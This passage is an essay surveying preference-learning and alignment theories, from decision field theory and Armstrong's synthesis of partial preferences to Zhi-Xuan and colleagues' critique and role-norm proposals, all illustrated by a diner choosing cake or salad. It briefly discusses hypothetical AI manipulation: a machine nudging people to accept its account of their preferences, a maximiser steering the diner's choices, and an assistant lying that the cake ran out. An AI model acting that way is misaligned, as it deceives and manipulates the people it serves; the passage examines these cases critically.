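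Stage 6 counts against this explanation. Sotala reports that as an outcome gets closer, attention to punishments rises more steeply than attention to rewards. If sleepiness is the punishment, she should think about it more as the trolley approaches, and take more salad. The theory can still fit her behaviour if missing the cake feels like a punishment, but that would need separate evidence.

Unlike the other methods, this one makes predictions about decision time. If her deliberation starts out biased toward cake, she should choose cake quickly and take longer on the days she ends up with salad. If she chooses cake because she is hurried, she should go back to salad when the waiter leaves the trolley by the table for ten minutes. If she still takes cake, the most likely explanation is that she values it more when it is in front of her. The version of the theory that Sotala describes can't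 represent that because it keeps the payoffs fixed, an assumption Sotala thought was plainly false of people.

Sotala argued that the concept of a utility function misleads people who apply it to humans, without denying that some enormously complicated utility function could represent a person's preferences. Utility functions suit a machine we want to be predictable and stable, but they leave out where a person's motives come from, why they change, and what happens during deliberation. Sotala had come across decision field theory only two days earlier and didn't vouch for its accuracy.

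Commenters replied that a model is useful only if it predicts better than its rivals, and that very simple models often predict well. Economists who assume roughly rational buyers can forecast that people will buy less of something when its price rises, and that a cap on rents will cause a shortage of flats. One commenter doubted that decision field theory's extra accuracy would justify its complexity outside the laboratory. Another answered that the forecast about prices is trivial. Sotala conceded that it can be useful to treat people as having utility functions, if one remembers that this is a simplification for certain situations.

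Both sides have a point about the diner. If the price of cake doubles, the simple model is enough to predict that she and others like her will eat less of it, but her friend can't use it to decide what to order. Her friend might be able to use decision field theory, since it separates what she wants (the payoffs) from how her attention moves. One commenter found the theory hopeful for this reason, and even too optimistic compared with prospect theory, whose reference point may have no objective basis. But the separation holds only if the theory is right about which parts of the process are attention and which are desire.

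### Assembling a utility function from partial preferences

All these methods work from what the diner does. Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that you can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes by observing behaviour, and in 2019 Armstrong proposed starting from what goes on in the person's head. People compare imagined situations, usually changing one thing and holding the rest constant, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor". Armstrong calls these comparisons partial preferences and proposes combining them into a single utility function.

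The procedure has roughly four steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences and how strong they are, mostly by asking short hypothetical questions that don't push the person into an unusual state of mind.
2. Work out what the person's concepts refer to, by checking which things in the world they vary with.
3. Extend each partial preference to situations the person has never considered, and put them all on a common scale.
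4. Add them up, after letting the person's preferences about their own preferences raise or lower the weights.

Suppose the diner prefers the taste of cake, with a weight of 3, and prefers an alert afternoon to a sleepy one, with a weight of 2. Cake then scores higher by 1. But she also wishes she cared more about her afternoons, and if this doubles the weight of alertness, salad scores higher by 1. The timing of her orders matters only as evidence about the weights, as does anything else that reveals how she thinks.

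This gets around the theorem about behaviour because two people who act alike can have different thoughts. It also requires a normative assumption, which Armstrong states openly, that we should count these mental comparisons as preferences. Armstrong chose to produce a utility function because it is more likely than other kinds of preference to stay stable in a machine that can modify itself, and aimed for one that is adequate rather than elegant. The procedure leaves many choices open, such as how to set the common scale, and Armstrong hoped they wouldn't matter much so long as every version avoided disasters. They do matter a great deal in the lunch example, where a slightly different scale changes the result from salad to cake.

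A sceptic who values the existence of happy conscious experiences asked how anyone could extend that preference to all possible situations without first knowing which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong had suggested that standard machine learning could extend it, but he agreed that it couldn't yet do this and assigned the problem to the second step. The diner would face the same difficulty if she didn't want to eat anything that had suffered and the restaurant served oysters, because she would need to know whether oysters can suffer.

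Another critic pointed out that once we have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no "actual preferences" to check the answer against. Armstrong accepted this, and speaks of synthesising a person's utility function rather than learning it. So if two versions of the procedure give different answers about what she wants for lunch, neither is factually wrong. The most obvious sign of failure would be that she rejects the result, but Armstrong expected people to reject almost any account of their true preferences that came from a machine, because it came from a machine. He suggested that in some circumstances we might want the machine to nudge people gently towards accepting it. A reader objected that people who found out about this would trust the machine even less. If the machine may change her mind until she agrees, her agreement is also no longer evidence that it got her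 preferences right.

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong also tried the procedure on a made-up agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. Working through the example suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. With real people, the first step is the hardest. The men who explained why they liked a face they had rejected would presumably have answered short hypothetical questions about that face just as confidently.

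### Asking what a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise a common approach to making AI systems behave well, which they call preferentist. It assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that an AI system is safe if it acts on people's preferences. They reject all three assumptions, partly because people cannot always rank their options and have limited ability to reason about them.

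Their main objection is that people construct preferences from values and reasons. They suggest modelling this as three steps: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. On this model, the diner may judge taste and health the same way on both days but weigh them differently when the trolley arrives. They also propose assuming resource rationality, and so treating choices that took longer as better evidence. This favours salad if she thought hard about her advance orders, but not if she ticked a box in two seconds.

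Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not object to learning a utility function for a narrow task such as buying groceries. The problem arises when a machine helps someone across many settings and adds up the results. If we set the worse option at 0 in each setting, the best lunch is worth 2.20 when she orders ahead and 1.39 at the table. A machine that maximised the total would therefore try to get her to order ahead, even though nothing in the data shows that she likes doing so. It would do this only because of where we put the two zeros. If we had set the better option at 0 in both settings, the best lunch would be worth the same in each, and the machine would have no reason to steer her towards either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing such systems to have no preference between settings, but say it is unclear how to do this on a large scale.

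One proposal is that assistants with a broad remit should follow the norms of their role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what someone wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and won't help to harm others. Different roles have different norms. A waiter should bring a customer the cake she asks for, but a dietitian she has hired might remind her what she ordered yesterday.

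They argue that companies already train language models in roughly this way, although the companies describe it as learning people's preferences. The people who compare pairs of answers usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would like to receive. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts this reading and adds that the training data are a snapshot, while people and their norms keep changing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also adopts the critique and traces the reliance on such comparisons to revealed preference theory in economics.

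An assistant that follows these norms still needs psychology. It has to estimate what the diner values and tell manipulation from acceptable influence, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit is not obvious. The norms can also conflict. Under them, a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, but an assistant should also respect her autonomy. When she wants to swap yesterday's salad for cake, the first norm supports serving the salad and the second supports serving the cake. *Positive Alignment* (2026) allows that the norms of a role may sometimes override preferences, but this doesn't settle whether they should in this case. The norms are incomplete if two conscientious assistants can follow them and serve her different lunches.

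A sensible assistant would ask a person beforehand whether her advance order should stand. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choosing between ways of choosing only creates another choice situation, with its own timing and influences. So her answer doesn't reveal a true preference behind her advance order and her later choice. But it does give the assistant her permission, which may be all it needs.

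*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a problem that even permission doesn't solve. People have preferences at several levels and over several periods, and it is unclear which level should have authority. They also form some of these preferences while interacting with the system meant to serve them. If an assistant orders salad for a year, the diner may come to like it. Her satisfaction would then look the same whether the assistant had respected her wishes or shaped them. To tell the difference, we would need a record of what she wanted beforehand and what the assistant did to change it.

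Someone also has to decide what the norms are. The restaurant may earn more from cake, and her health insurer may prefer salad, so neither should set her assistant's norms alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them. Where that is impractical, they would accept norms that people would agree to if they did negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that when time and computing power are short, systems use approximations of such an agreement that need less of both.

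Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, share the objection to preferences but distrust negotiation, because people with bad values can agree on bad norms. They would fix a minimum standard in advance, requiring an AI system to try to be competent at what the user is trying to do, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the law. They treat honesty as a limit because a system that aimed only at results would learn to tell helpful lies. The diner's assistant could say that the cake had run out. She would eat the salad and might well be glad of it that evening, but Kazeev and Phan would forbid the lie however well it worked. Their standard doesn't settle whether she should have salad or cake, because they let users set their own goals.
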